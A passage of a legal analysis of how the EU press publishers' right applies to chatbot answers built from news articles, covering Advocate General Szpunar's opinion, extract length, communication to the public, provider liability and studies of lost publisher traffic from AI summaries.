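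Finally, suppose that three other outlets covered the reopening. A regional daily examined the council's finances, a shipping website described the engine, and a radio station interviewed residents for its website. The chatbot fetches all four reports and combines them into 200 words. If it takes only facts, the press publishers' right does not cover the answer. Any one outlet would also struggle to claim a fact that all four reported.

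The result is less certain if the chatbot also borrows each outlet's wording. Each publisher has its own right, so a court would compare the answer with one article at a time. The whole answer might replace all four articles, even though the expression taken from any one of them would replace very little. If the reused expression must itself be extensive enough to replace an article, all four publishers would lose, even though the answer consisted largely of their writing. A court could avoid this by asking whether the reader still needs the article after reading the whole answer, but under that test a single borrowed phrase could make an otherwise lawful synthesis infringing.

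The table shows how these answers fare if the Court adopts Szpunar's test.

| | Reader still needs the article | Reader no longer needs the article |
|---|---|---|
| **Article's expression not recognisable** | One bare fact: free (clear) | Every fact in a new order and new words: free (clear); synthesis of facts from four outlets: free (clear) |
| **Article's expression recognisable** | One striking sentence: free (fairly clear); a longer quotation: free on the test, but doubtful under Article 15(1) (uncertain) | Close paraphrase: infringes (clear); synthesis that borrows some expression from each outlet: uncertain |

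The bare fact would be free to use in either column. The bottom left cell is harder because the CJEU's press release contrasts answers that only report facts with answers that reuse enough expression to replace the article, and a quotation that leaves readers wanting to read the rest does neither.

Many real answers would fall between the reordered facts and the close paraphrase. If the chatbot kept the bell at the beginning and the cake at the end but rearranged everything between them, the article would probably still be recognisable, because those are its most distinctive features. The newspaper would have a weaker case if the chatbot kept only the order. Reporters usually put the most important fact first, so two independent reports of a council vote often follow the same order. The order would help the newspaper more in the ferry story, because hardly anyone else would begin with a bell.

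Natalia Lener-Bobek, a Polish technology lawyer, told Rzeczpospolita that the principle is simple: a chatbot is free to report an event in its own words, and infringes only when it copies an article's style and arrangement so closely that the answer replaces the article. The principle is simple for the clear cases in the table, but the word "style" could mislead. A chatbot that described a different ferry in a different town with the same dry humour would imitate the reporter's manner without reusing the article. Naming the newspaper as the source shouldn't count against a chatbot either, because that makes the source recognisable, not its form of expression.

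### Analysis: a full list of facts can replace the article and stay free

The reordered facts could draw as many readers away from the newspaper as the close paraphrase, but only the paraphrase infringes. A chatbot company could avoid infringing by instructing its model to rearrange the material and drop the reporter's phrases. Publishers might still lose just as many readers, and they regard that loss as the main harm.

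This follows directly from the rule that facts are free. To help the newspaper, the Court would have to hold that individually free facts stop being free when someone repeats enough of them from the same article, and then decide how many is too many. The ferry story contains about a dozen facts, and a rival newspaper following it up would probably want most of them. The rival's website may also be an online service that Article 15 covers, so a rule against complete lists of facts could restrict ordinary journalism as well as chatbots.

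Publishers could argue instead that the list copies the journalist's selection. Another reporter might have left out the cake and mentioned how many passengers the ferry carries. The Court accepted in *Infopaq* that choosing can be creative, so selection could plausibly count as part of an article's form of expression.

But the Court was talking about words, and a selection of facts is harder to separate from the facts. In a story of 113 words, anyone who repeats all the facts also repeats the selection. Protecting the selection would give the newspaper the control over its news that Szpunar says it should not have. It makes more sense to count selection as one sign of recognisable reuse, alongside order, emphasis and phrasing, than to treat it as enough on its own.

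The distinction between the two answers still has some practical value for the newspaper, because a chatbot that has to avoid the bell and the cake produces a duller text. People who enjoy the newspaper's writing then have a reason to visit its site. This helps a newspaper with good writers more than one that mostly publishes traffic reports.

### How short is "very short"?

The exemption for very short extracts has no agreed maximum length. Germany has come closest to setting one. Its 2013 law, a national forerunner of the press publishers' right, exempted individual words and the smallest excerpts. In 2015, in a dispute between Google and VG Media, a body that collected payments for publishers, an arbitration board at the German patent office proposed a limit of seven words, not counting the user's search terms. The opening sentence of the ferry story would have exceeded that limit, because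 even a search for "Kisrév ferry" would leave nine other words.

The proposal never became a settled rule. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that Germany could not enforce the 2013 law because it had not notified the European Commission beforehand. A 2020 German draft to implement the Directive would have allowed services to show a headline, a preview image of up to 128 by 128 pixels and up to three seconds of sound or video. This was close to Like Company's view that only the title is free. The final German law dropped the numerical limits and kept the Directive's general phrase.

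France and Italy considered the effect on the reader instead. Under France's 2019 law, the exemption for very short extracts must not make the publishers' right ineffective, which happens if the extracts replace the publication or save the reader from having to consult it. Italy's 2021 law defines a very short extract as any part of a publication that does not remove the need to read the whole article.

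The French and Italian rules sound alike but can lead to opposite results. Italian law defines a very short extract as one that doesn't replace the need to read the article, while French law requires the extract to be very short and also not to replace the article. Suppose the chatbot quotes the first three sentences of the ferry story, 52 words in total. In Italy, Google could argue that the extract qualifies because readers still need the article to learn about the fares, the detour and the cake. In France, a court would first have to accept that almost half of the article is very short, which seems unlikely.

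Szpunar's substitution element closely resembles the wording of both laws, but that does not show that he took it from either. Neither law binds the Court of Justice. Because Article 15(1) fully harmonises the right, the phrase should have the same meaning throughout the EU.

The Court considered a similar phrase in copyright law in Case C-598/24, which concerned a Romanian rule limiting the exception for news reporting to short extracts. According to Managing IP's *Social media posts can be copyright-protected works*, the Court accepted this limit. It noted that EU legislation sets no formal limit on length and said that a use must go no further than the purpose of informing people justifies. It also made a reservation for very short texts, which is sensible because it is hard to take a meaningful extract from a ten-word post.

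The ruling is only a partial guide to Article 15. The news reporting exception requires a purpose for using an extract, so a court can ask how long an extract that purpose justifies. Anyone can use a very short extract of a press publication without giving a purpose, so a court can't judge its length the same way. But the ruling suggests that the Court would be reluctant to set a word limit.

A fixed word limit would also be a problem, because eleven words are a trivial part of a 6,000-word investigation but a tenth of the ferry story, and they might be a third of a news flash. A percentage limit would be too generous with long articles, as Like Company objected. If courts rely on the exemption's purpose instead, they can consider the lengths of the extract and the article, and how much of the news the extract gives away. But neither publishers nor chatbot companies can then be sure of the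 result beforehand.

### Analysis: a longer quotation may pass the test and still need permission

The 52-word quotation raises the same problem as four paragraphs copied from a long investigation. On a literal reading of Szpunar's test, it does not infringe, because readers still need the article. But apart from Italy's definition, it is hard to find a reading of "very short" that would cover almost half of an article.

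If Szpunar's test cannot be reconciled with the Directive's exemption for very short extracts, the Directive has to prevail over an Advocate General's formula. The Court could reconcile them by following Italy and treating every extract that leaves readers needing the article as very short. But the legislators would then have chosen an odd phrase, because it could cover four paragraphs, which are not very short in any ordinary sense, however long the article is.

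The French approach fits the Directive better. An extract would have to be very short, and even then a court could deny it the exemption if it replaced the article. The 52-word quotation would then need permission, and Szpunar's full test would apply only to reworded answers.

This approach would be worse for chatbots when one copied sentence conveys the whole story, because a French court could then find that the exemption doesn't apply. But a chatbot can easily avoid this by stating the same fact in different words, so a stricter rule on quotation doesn't reduce the public's access to the news.

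Follow-up questions make the conflict worse. A user could ask for the beginning of the ferry story, then the next part, then the end. Each reply might leave a reason to open the article, but together they would reproduce it. The Hungarian court was worried about users compiling answers in this way. Assessing each reply separately would be artificial when the chatbot has supplied the whole article in one conversation. The right approach is harder to determine if three users each receive a different third, since none of them has the whole article.

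Some longer quotations would be lawful anyway, because the exception for quotation in criticism or review also applies to the press publishers' right. In *Pelham*, the Court said that a quotation must enter into a kind of dialogue with the work it quotes. A chatbot might meet this condition if it quotes two versions of a politician's speech to show where newspapers disagree, but probably not if it repeats three sentences because they are well written.

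### Investigations, commentary and interviews

The ferry reporter could have gathered the facts in an afternoon. Suppose instead that a journalist spends eight months reading 400 public contracts and discovers that a minister's brother-in-law owns the companies that won twelve of them. A chatbot can report that discovery in one sentence without infringing the right, because the right doesn't protect facts. The right is therefore least useful for protecting the discovery, which may have been the most expensive part of the article to produce.

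The right is still useful for a long investigation, which has more expression to protect, and a one-sentence answer doesn't replace the investigation for a reader who wants the evidence. A more detailed answer might list the investigation's twelve contracts in new words. Each contract is a fact, and the dates determine their order. But choosing those twelve from 400 took months of work, and nobody would arrive at the same list by chance.

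Whether that choice is part of the article's form of expression should depend on how the journalist made it. If the twelve are all the contracts that went to the brother-in-law's companies, the list is the finding itself, and anyone doing the same research would produce it. If there were sixty such contracts and the journalist picked the twelve that best showed how the scheme developed, the choice is part of how the article tells the story. An answer that used the same twelve episodes to make the same points would then look much more like recognisable reuse. The published accounts of the opinion do not settle this, and a publisher could reasonably argue for protection in both cases.

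Figures that a newspaper calculates are another difficult case. If reporters work out from timetable data that one bus in seven arrives late, that figure did not exist before they calculated it. But it describes the buses, and another team with the same data and method should get the same result. So it is best treated as a fact, even though the newspaper paid for the work.

The value of commentary often lies in its argument. A columnist might claim that the Kisrév ferry will never pay for itself because most residents travel free and visitors come only in July. This argument is more than a mere fact, so recital 57 does not clearly exclude it from protection. But it is also not a form of expression. Copyright law protects how authors express their ideas but not the ideas themselves, and Szpunar's emphasis on the specific form of expression suggests the same limit here.

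Arguments are harder to summarise without following their structure, though. A summary of the council's decision can put the price before or after the vote, but the columnist's conclusion makes sense only alongside the reasons for it. A court would have to distinguish the steps the argument needs from the examples, comparisons and jokes the columnist chose. If the columnist compares the ferry to an umbrella that opens only in dry weather, a chatbot can explain the problem with the visitor numbers without repeating that comparison.

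An interview article contains the interviewee's expression as well as the newspaper's. It is a fact that Somogyi made the remark about the engine, and a chatbot that repeats the remark takes very little from the newspaper. An answer that reproduces most of an exclusive interview takes much more, even though the words are mainly the interviewee's. The newspaper asked the questions, transcribed the replies and decided which to keep, and the Directive's definition of a press publication allows it to include material other than journalistic writing. A long extract could therefore be a recognisable reuse of the publication, whoever first spoke the words.

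### Objections to the line since the opinion

The ChatGPT analysis that Hetzscholdt published on the day of the opinion lists market substitution among the opinion's main gaps from rights owners' point of view. An AI-written assessment has little authority of its own, but publishers have every reason to make this objection, because a newspaper could lose its whole audience to accurate lists of facts and have no claim.

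The best reply is that newspapers have always been able to take readers from each other by reporting the same facts. AI may justify new protection, but that is for legislators to decide, because a court could create it only by stretching the meaning of "form of expression".

Schrepel objects that Szpunar's opinion gives little evidence for its claims about the market. He counted such claims in 34 of its 239 points, and 18 of those 34 cite no source. According to Schrepel, the only figure in them is a marketing site's statistic, disputed by Google, on searches that end without a click. The opinion otherwise cites no measurements of traffic, prices or substitution. Schrepel also objects that Szpunar decides what the right covers before describing the resulting market, whereas an economist would start with the market.

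This weakens Szpunar's suggestion that chatbot answers and the press may benefit each other. It affects the line between facts and expression much less, because that line comes from the legislation and would be the same even if every answer lost a publisher a visit. Schrepel himself accepts that the claims are not wrong merely because they lack sources. Evidence will matter more when a national court has to decide whether readers still need a particular article. It would then help the judge to know how many people who saw the answer also opened the link.

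Companies that build chatbots have difficulty knowing in advance which answers are lawful. KIberblick notes that the opinion does not specify what precautions a provider should take. It suggests telling the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages and comparing answers with the original. Software can easily find shared wording, since the system already has the article's text. It would have more trouble detecting that an answer opens and closes with the same details as the article in different words, and it can't determine what each reader still wants to find out.

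A company can manage that uncertainty because an answer infringes only if both elements are present. If its answers contain no recognisable expression from the article, the company doesn't have to predict anyone's reading habits. It can instruct the model to extract the facts first and then write the answer from those facts alone, without access to the article. Some risk would remain, since the list of facts might preserve the article's order, but a close paraphrase would be much less likely.

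Bonadio and colleagues, who are Google-funded academics, wrote before the opinion, but their word-for-word rule is still the clearest alternative for AI companies. They could say that the close paraphrase of the ferry story shares too few exact phrases with the article to count as copying, and that protecting publishers against it gives them something very like copyright without requiring originality. Their rule would certainly be easier to apply. But the reordered version shows that a chatbot can report everything in the ferry story without imitating it, so banning the close paraphrase would not keep any facts from readers.

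## Making articles available to the public, and who is responsible

If a chatbot gives one person a close paraphrase of the ferry story, the answer counts as a reproduction under Szpunar's test. It is less clear whether the chatbot has also made the article available to the public, because only one person has seen the answer.

A website makes its articles available to anyone who visits. It is less clear whether a chatbot does, because its answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and the next person to ask may get different wording. According to the CJEU's press release on the opinion, Szpunar thinks the making-available right is infringed, as a rule, when the article's form of expression is "systematically" recognisable in answers to users' questions about it. As in the reproduction test, it must be recognisable enough that users no longer need the original.

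### How private answers can add up to a public

In the Court of Justice's case law, "the public" means an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential recipients. In 2020 the Court held that someone who had emailed a photograph to a Swedish court as evidence had not communicated it to the public, because it went only to a closed group of officials. A Gemini answer shown to one user looks even more private.

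The members of a public don't have to receive the material at the same time. In *SGAE*, a 2006 case about televisions in hotel bedrooms, the Court counted guests who would occupy the rooms one after another as part of the public. It has also held that people need only have access to the material, whether or not they use it. People who separately ask Gemini about the same article could therefore form a public.

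But a hotel television shows every guest the same broadcast, while a chatbot's answers vary. This is probably why Szpunar requires systematic reuse. If nearly everyone who asks about the ferry story gets the close paraphrase, the newspaper's expression is available on request, much as it would be on a web page. If only one person in 500 gets it and the rest get just the facts, nobody can choose to read the newspaper's version through the chatbot.

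A court applying the word "systematically" would still have to decide what share of answers is enough. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions a month about one newspaper's articles, and 2% of the answers are close paraphrases. That is 20,000 answers, possibly more than the newspaper has readers, but 2% is hard to call systematic. The rate seems a better measure than the number for this right, because the right concerns what people can obtain when they choose to. The newspaper could still complain about the 20,000 answers as reproductions.

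The rate also depends on which questions the court counts. "Is the Kisrév ferry running?" will rarely produce more than a fact, but "Summarise the article about the ferry" often might. A provider could make its rate look tiny by including every question about the subject. A fairer rate would count only requests for an account of the article, because readers on the newspaper's own site also have to open the article's page before they can read it.

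Systematic reuse consists of many recognisable answers, so a publisher who can prove it will normally have a claim for reproduction too. The right of making available to the public still matters because the exceptions Google relies on permit only copying and would not excuse giving the public access.

### When the article is already free to read

Google raises an objection that applies only to the making-available right. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on copyright rules applying to AI chatbot* (2025) reports Google's argument that the chatbot does not reach the "new public" that the Court's case law requires. According to William Fry's *CJEU to Rule on AI Chatbots and Copyright in Landmark Case*, Google reasons that the chatbot's users could have read the original online. Bonadio and colleagues, whose research Google funded, also argue that grounded summaries reach no new public.

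When someone passes on material that the public can already access with the rightholder's permission, the Court treats this as a fresh communication only if it uses different technical means from the original or reaches people the rightholder did not have in mind (a "new public"). Either is enough. In 2013, for example, the Court held that a company streaming television broadcasts over the internet needed permission, even though its viewers were entitled to watch the same programmes on a television set. When both communications take place on the open web, the technical means are usually the same, so the outcome depends on whether there is a new public.

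In *Svensson* (2014), a company gave its customers links to articles that four journalists had written and a Swedish newspaper had published on its free website. The Court held that the links made the articles available, but not to a new public, because the site was already open to every internet user. A link that let people get round a restriction, such as a subscribers-only limit, would have reached a new public and needed permission.

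*Svensson* appears to help Google, because balatonkornyeke.hu was also open to everyone. *Renckhoff* (2018) helps it much less. In that case, a pupil used a photograph of Córdoba from a travel site in a Spanish presentation, which the school then put on its website. Anyone who could visit the school's site could also have visited the travel site. The Court still found a new public, reasoning that the photographer had agreed to publication only for the travel site's visitors.

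The Court treated the photograph differently from a link for two main reasons. If a photographer withdraws a picture from the travel site, links to it stop working, but the school's copy stays online. Links also help the internet function by letting people find things, which a second copy of a picture does not do in the same way.

| Use | Where the reader gets the material | If the rightholder deletes the original | Does the user of the material need permission? |
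|---|---|---|---|
| Link (*Svensson*) | The original site | The link stops working | No, if the original is free to access |
| Embedded image (*VG Bild-Kunst*) | The original site, inside another page | The image disappears | Only if the rightholder uses effective measures against embedding |
| Re-posted photograph (*Renckhoff*) | The second site | The copy remains | Yes |
| Grounded answer | The chatbot | New answers may lose their source, unless the system has a stored copy | On Szpunar's view, yes, if the reuse is recognisable, substitutive and systematic |

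A grounded answer resembles a re-posted photograph in the way that matters most to publishers, because the reader gets the material without loading the publisher's page. Google has a stronger argument about control. If a chatbot fetches the live page for every answer, the publisher can stop new answers by deleting the page, whereas the photographer in *Renckhoff* had no such power over the school's copy. But this still gives the publisher little control, since it has to delete its own article to keep it out of the chatbot.

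Szpunar discusses the requirement under a heading about whether "specific technical means are employed, or a new public is addressed". He concludes that systematic reuse infringes as a rule, so Google's argument does not generally protect it. *Renckhoff* is the more natural basis for that conclusion, since the newspaper's site and the chatbot both reach people over the internet. Relying on *Renckhoff* would also fit his rejection of implied consent.

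There is a further reason to reject Google's argument. Recital 57 of Directive 2019/790 says that, for online services, the press publishers' right should have the same scope as the older rights of reproduction and making available. If free publication exhausted the making-available right, an aggregator could show the public complete articles from any free news site, and publishers could object only under the reproduction right. The legislators had aggregators in mind and expressly exempted hyperlinks, so they are unlikely to have meant to exempt full copies of free articles by implication.

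### The user asks, but the provider answers

Publishers can sue over an infringing answer only if someone is legally responsible for it. Bonadio and colleagues would hold the user responsible for any copying. That would leave publishers with almost nobody to sue, because the press publishers' right does not apply to private, non-commercial use by individuals.

This defence is weakest against the making-available right. A person who asks to read something on their own screen might conceivably be the one who copies it, but they are not giving the public access to it. If thousands of people can get the same article's expression from Gemini, Google is the obvious candidate for the party making it available.

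The Court considered a similar division of tasks between user and provider in *VCAST* (2017), in which Szpunar was the Advocate General. VCAST's customers chose Italian television programmes, and its system received the broadcasts and recorded them to online storage. The Court held that the company could not rely on its customers' right to make private copies, because it was also giving them access to the programmes. A chatbot's user has even less influence over the result, since the provider's system selects the pages to fetch and generates the answer.

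The Munich Regional Court reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which licenses music in Germany for songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which the chatbot reproduced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The court disagreed, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and ran the models that determined the content of the answers. It held that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics in those answers and made them available to the public.

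*GEMA v OpenAI* was a copyright case about lyrics that the models had memorised in training, so it offers little guidance on how much of a news article an answer may reuse. Its reasoning on responsibility applies at least as strongly to grounding, where the provider's system obtains the text for the particular answer. The judgment was open to appeal when delivered, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. A regional court's ruling would not bind the Court of Justice in any event.

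In a later Munich case, about false statements, the Regional Court also treated an AI-generated text as the provider's own. Glyn Moody (2026) reports on the technology blog Techdirt that Google's AI Overviews had wrongly linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. The court issued a temporary injunction and classified Google as a direct infringer, because an AI Overview is Google's own content and not just a list of search results. A company can be responsible for a text and still have taken most of it from a newspaper, so this ruling would not help Google argue that an answer in its own words can't be a copy of anyone else's.

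### A rule for platforms, applied to a chatbot

According to the CJEU, Szpunar also considers the provider responsible for using press publications if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter such use credibly and effectively. KIberblick describes the standard as the precautions one can expect of a diligent operator.

This language closely follows the Court's 2021 judgment in *YouTube and Cyando*. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings that users uploaded without permission, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the file-hosting company Cyando over textbooks. The Court held that a platform does not itself communicate its users' uploads to the public unless it does more than provide the platform. It does communicate them if, for example, it knows or has reason to know, in a general sense, that users are sharing protected material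 illegally on the platform, and still does not take the technical measures that a reasonably diligent operator would take to counter this "credibly and effectively".

Under the judgment, a platform becomes responsible if it knowingly promotes illegal sharing. A financial model that encourages users to share illegally can be evidence of this, but merely seeking a profit is not enough.

The comparison is weak because YouTube's users chose and uploaded the recordings, so the Court had to decide when a company should answer for other people's infringements. Google's own system fetches the ferry story and composes Gemini's answer. That makes Google look more like a newspaper that has copied a rival's article, and telling its reporters not to copy would not protect the newspaper from liability.

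The law has also become stricter for YouTube since the events in that case. Under Article 17 of Directive 2019/790, a large platform that hosts user uploads is directly responsible for what it makes available. If it has no licence, it must show, among other things, that it made its best efforts to get one. Gemini is not that kind of platform, but it would be odd if a service that writes its own answers only had to discourage copying, while one that hosts other people's videos also had to try to get a licence.

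There is still a reasonable case for leniency. A newspaper's editor can read each article before it appears, whereas nobody at Google can read every answer Gemini gives. Strict liability would make a provider responsible for even rare failures, however careful it had been, and might lead it to stop answering questions about the news. It is less clear why publishers should bear the harm from those failures, but a few stray answers would do them little harm.

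Much then depends on which acts must be "inherent" in the business model. It makes more sense to ask whether the business depends on recognisable reuse that replaces articles than whether it involves fetching and using them. Gemini plainly does fetch and use news articles, and if that were enough, every provider of a grounded chatbot would be responsible automatically, whatever precautions it took. An app that promised its users any newspaper's stories without a visit to the newspaper would depend on reuse that replaces articles. The provider of a general chatbot that answers questions about subjects such as cooking and tax would normally have to be judged by its precautions.

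For the making-available right, those precautions may add little as a defence, because if a provider's answers systematically retell articles in recognisable form, its measures evidently don't work. The defence matters more for reproduction, where a single answer can infringe. Nobody would be responsible for an isolated close paraphrase if the provider had been careful, because the user is exempt too.

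### What counts as an appropriate measure?

According to Schrepel, Szpunar writes at point 238 of the opinion that Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place. Schrepel lists this among the opinion's statements about the market but does not identify the measures. One may involve "recitation", which Google's documentation for developers who build on Gemini lists among the reasons the system may stop generating an answer.

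The Hungarian court should be cautious about relying on point 238, which is a tentative observation ("seems") about facts that the court has to establish for itself. Like Company's claim also concerns 2023 and 2024, and Google's measures in 2026 don't show what it had in place then. The dolphin answer isn't evidence that the precautions worked either, since Gemini avoided copying the article largely by making things up.

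A standard of appropriate measures is workable for copied passages because the provider can use software to compare each answer with the article and rewrite or shorten any matching text. A provider that fetched articles without at least running this check would find it hard to show that it had been diligent.

Close paraphrase is harder to catch. A second language model could compare the order, emphasis and phrasing of the answer and the article, but this would cost money, slow the answer and sometimes block a harmless summary. In *YouTube and Cyando*, the Court referred to an operator "in its situation", so a judge could expect more of Google than of a company with five employees. That would be fair to the small company, but it would protect publishers less against some chatbots than others.

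The measures need not be perfect. A January 2026 Advocate General's opinion on an online edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts supports this, though on different facts. Mondaq's *Anne Frank Fonds case AG opinion on copyright territoriality and borderless technology* explains that, in the Advocate General's view, a publisher who blocks access from a country is not responsible when users there evade the block, unless the block is inadequate. Someone who asks Gemini for a summary isn't evading a restriction, so a provider should not be able to excuse a close paraphrase by pointing to that ordinary request. It would have a better excuse if the user had prompted the chatbot repeatedly to extract the article one sentence at a time.

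Courts could make the standard more precise by giving weight to complaints. Under *YouTube and Cyando*, a platform that knows about a specific illegal upload must quickly remove it or block access to it. A chatbot has no stored answer to remove, but a publisher could report that the chatbot keeps closely paraphrasing a particular article when asked about it, and the provider could stop using that article or shorten the chatbot's answers about it. Ignoring such a report would be good evidence that the provider's measures were not credible.

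### Proving systematic reuse

In civil cases, the party that alleges an infringement normally has to prove it, so a publisher would have to show that recognisable reuse is systematic. One screenshot cannot show that. According to Rijo, Like Company produced only one example, the dolphin answer. Even if that answer had copied the article exactly, it would have shown only what one user received.

A publisher could gather better evidence by testing the chatbot. It might choose 50 recent articles at random, write four questions about each, and ask every question five times from fresh accounts. It could then compare the 1,000 answers with the articles, preferably with the help of an independent expert who recorded the date, the wording and any links. The questions should resemble those readers ask. The simplicity of the requests helped the claimant in *GEMA v OpenAI*. If a publisher asked Gemini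 to "retell this article as closely as you can", Google could argue that the publisher had caused the infringement itself.

The publisher's server records could help connect an answer to an article. If Google's software fetched the page a second before the answer appeared, the chatbot probably used that page. But the lack of a visit would prove little, because the chatbot might have used a copy in Google's search index.

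Directive 2004/48 on the enforcement of intellectual property rights already gives publishers some help with evidence. A court can order the other side to produce evidence it controls once the claimant has presented what it can reasonably obtain and specified what is missing. Member States may also let courts accept a reasonable sample as evidence where there are many copies. These rules fit chatbot answers well because a publisher could use its test to justify an order for Google's records of which pages the system fetched and what it answered.

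Those records contain other people's private conversations, so a court would have to limit what the publisher sees. An American court did this in the copyright litigation between *The New York Times* and OpenAI, when it ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from 20 million ChatGPT conversations and hand them over. A European court could order a much smaller sample, limited to answers for which the system fetched the publisher's pages, and have an expert examine it in confidence.

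The burden of proof is less clear for the provider's precautions. The press release's wording suggests that the absence of appropriate measures is one of the conditions for responsibility. If so, the publisher would formally have to prove that Google's systems lacked such measures. It would be more sensible to require the publisher to prove the reuse, and then require the provider to explain and document its measures. This is a narrower version of the proposal at the hearing that Google should have to prove that its system does not reproduce content.

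Even repeated tests of today's Gemini would reveal little about the chatbot's answers in 2023 and 2024, when it used different models. Unless Like Company saved more answers at the time, its best evidence of systematic reuse would be whatever records Google still holds.

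## Evidence on lost visits and reused wording

Szpunar's test raises the factual questions of whether people still open an article after reading a chatbot's answer and how much of the article's form of expression the answer reuses. Researchers have studied the first question much more than the second.

Szpunar is fairly optimistic about visits. According to Schrepel, he suggests at point 233 that chatbot answers may complement the press rather than replace it. But the opinion's only market statistic, the disputed figure for "zero-click" searches (those that end without a click on any result), supports the opposite view.

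Zero-click figures are weak evidence of substitution. SparkToro, a market research company, calculated from Similarweb's traffic data that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. But that figure includes searches by people who only checked the weather or gave up, and Google was answering simple questions on its results page years before it used AI to do so. To measure how AI answers affect visits, researchers have to compare people who see them with similar people who don't.

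### An experiment that hid Google's AI summaries

The best comparison of this kind covers AI Overviews, not chatbots such as Gemini. Both can write answers from fetched web pages, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes Overviews as closer to retrieval-augmented generation than to answers from a model's memory. But an Overview appears above a list of links without the user asking for it, whereas someone who opens a chatbot has already decided to ask for an answer.

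For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited Americans through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. In January and February 2026, 1,065 of them used a Chrome extension for up to two weeks. The extension recorded what they did in the browser and could alter Google's pages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group used Google as normal. For the second, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap, so few people noticed the change. For the third, it sent searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search.

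About 42% of searches triggered an Overview. In those searches, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 unpaid results, compared with 0.61 for people for whom the extension hid it. The summaries therefore reduced clicks by about 38%. In searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked equally often, which is strong evidence that the summaries caused the difference. People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. Across all searches, the loss was roughly ten clicks per hundred searches.

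A revision in June 2026 put the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land. Either figure is hard to reconcile with synergy as a general effect of AI summaries. However, both figures are averages over every kind of website, including shops and recipe collections, and the participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers in one country, so the loss for news sites could be larger or smaller.

### Browsing records and publishers' own figures

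The Pew Research Center's study, first published in July 2025, is better known but can't establish cause. For the study, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues followed the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025, including 68,879 distinct Google searches (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). People clicked on a search result in 15% of their visits to pages without an AI Overview and 8% of their visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only about 1% of those visits, far too few to make up the difference.

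Google shows Overviews more often for long queries and questions, which people might answer without clicking even without an Overview. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for such features and for each person's habits, and the difference remained. They had to reconstruct what people had seen by collecting the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and some pages will have changed by then. The study still matters because it observed ordinary browsing, and its result is similar to that of the later experiment.

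Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in languages that the American launch of Overviews presumably did not affect. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a fall of about 15% in traffic to English articles, while *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a fall of about 5% in referrals from search, though Google disputes the measure. These figures also cover visits that had nothing to do with an Overview, so it is unsurprising that they are smaller than the losses in the experiment. Wikipedia may also be a poor guide to news, because people often consult it for a single fact.

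European evidence is thin, partly because Google launched AI Overviews in France only on 22 July 2026. *AI Overviews* (Fernandez, 2026), an article for a French marketing agency, reports an analysis of 963 web domains by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. The median click-through rate fell by 23.1% for sites where more than 20% of queries triggered a summary. But Ahrefs compared the 28 days before the launch with only nine days after it, in late July, when many French people are on holiday and may be searching for different things. French general-news sites had about 22% fewer visits in September 2026 than a year earlier, though Fernandez rightly does not attribute the whole decline to Google.

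Publishers themselves often report larger losses. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the British competition authority that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That figure is the worst case, and DMG Media was trying to persuade a regulator to act. UCLA Anderson Review reports that *Business Insider* lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, but Google introduced AI Overviews only in 2024, so they can't account for the earlier losses.

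### When a missing click means a satisfied reader

A person who doesn't click may have found what they wanted, lost interest or believed a wrong answer. Szpunar's test is whether the reader still needs the article, so a fall in clicks is only indirect evidence that an answer has removed that need.

Agarwal and Sen have some evidence that the summaries satisfied people. Dissatisfied users would be expected to search again, but the experiment found no increase in follow-up searches. In a survey at the end, people who had seen Overviews and people who hadn't gave almost identical ratings for satisfaction and ease of finding answers, according to ISB's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*. The title of an August 2026 paper by Stephanie Wang and four colleagues, quoted by Lazuk (2026) in *Examining New Research*, reports the same combination of fewer referrals to publishers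 and no better experience for users.

In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI-generated answers can substitute for visits to outside sources. That conclusion is reasonable for web searches as a whole, but they surveyed people about two weeks of searching, so their results can't show which answers replaced which articles. Pew's data can't show this either. People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one, but the researchers counted a session as over if someone left the browser for five seconds, which people do for many reasons.

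The revised experiment found no evidence that the visits publishers lost to Overviews were mainly low-value ones. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports no measurable difference in how long people stayed, how often they left after one page or how often they returned to the search results. If Overviews had mainly spared people from opening pages they would have left at once, the remaining visits would have been longer and more engaged on average.

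A better argument for synergy is that links in AI answers also bring visitors. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, describes a website that opted out of Google's AI features to see what it would lose. The test suggested that AI Overviews and AI Mode had been sending the site about a fifth of its clicks, although its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out. The test covered one site and measured the value of appearing in existing summaries. When a site opts out, Google can still show people a summary drawn from the site's competitors. A publisher can therefore gain from appearing in AI answers even if publishers as a whole would have more readers without those answers.

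Lost visits and substitution can also occur without each other in individual cases. Like Company loses no visit when someone who would never have opened the dolphin article reads about it in Gemini, even if the answer tells them all they want to know. Another person might mean to open the article and forget, although the answer left out the part they cared about. Click studies count the second case as a lost visit and miss the first.

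### What people do after using a chatbot

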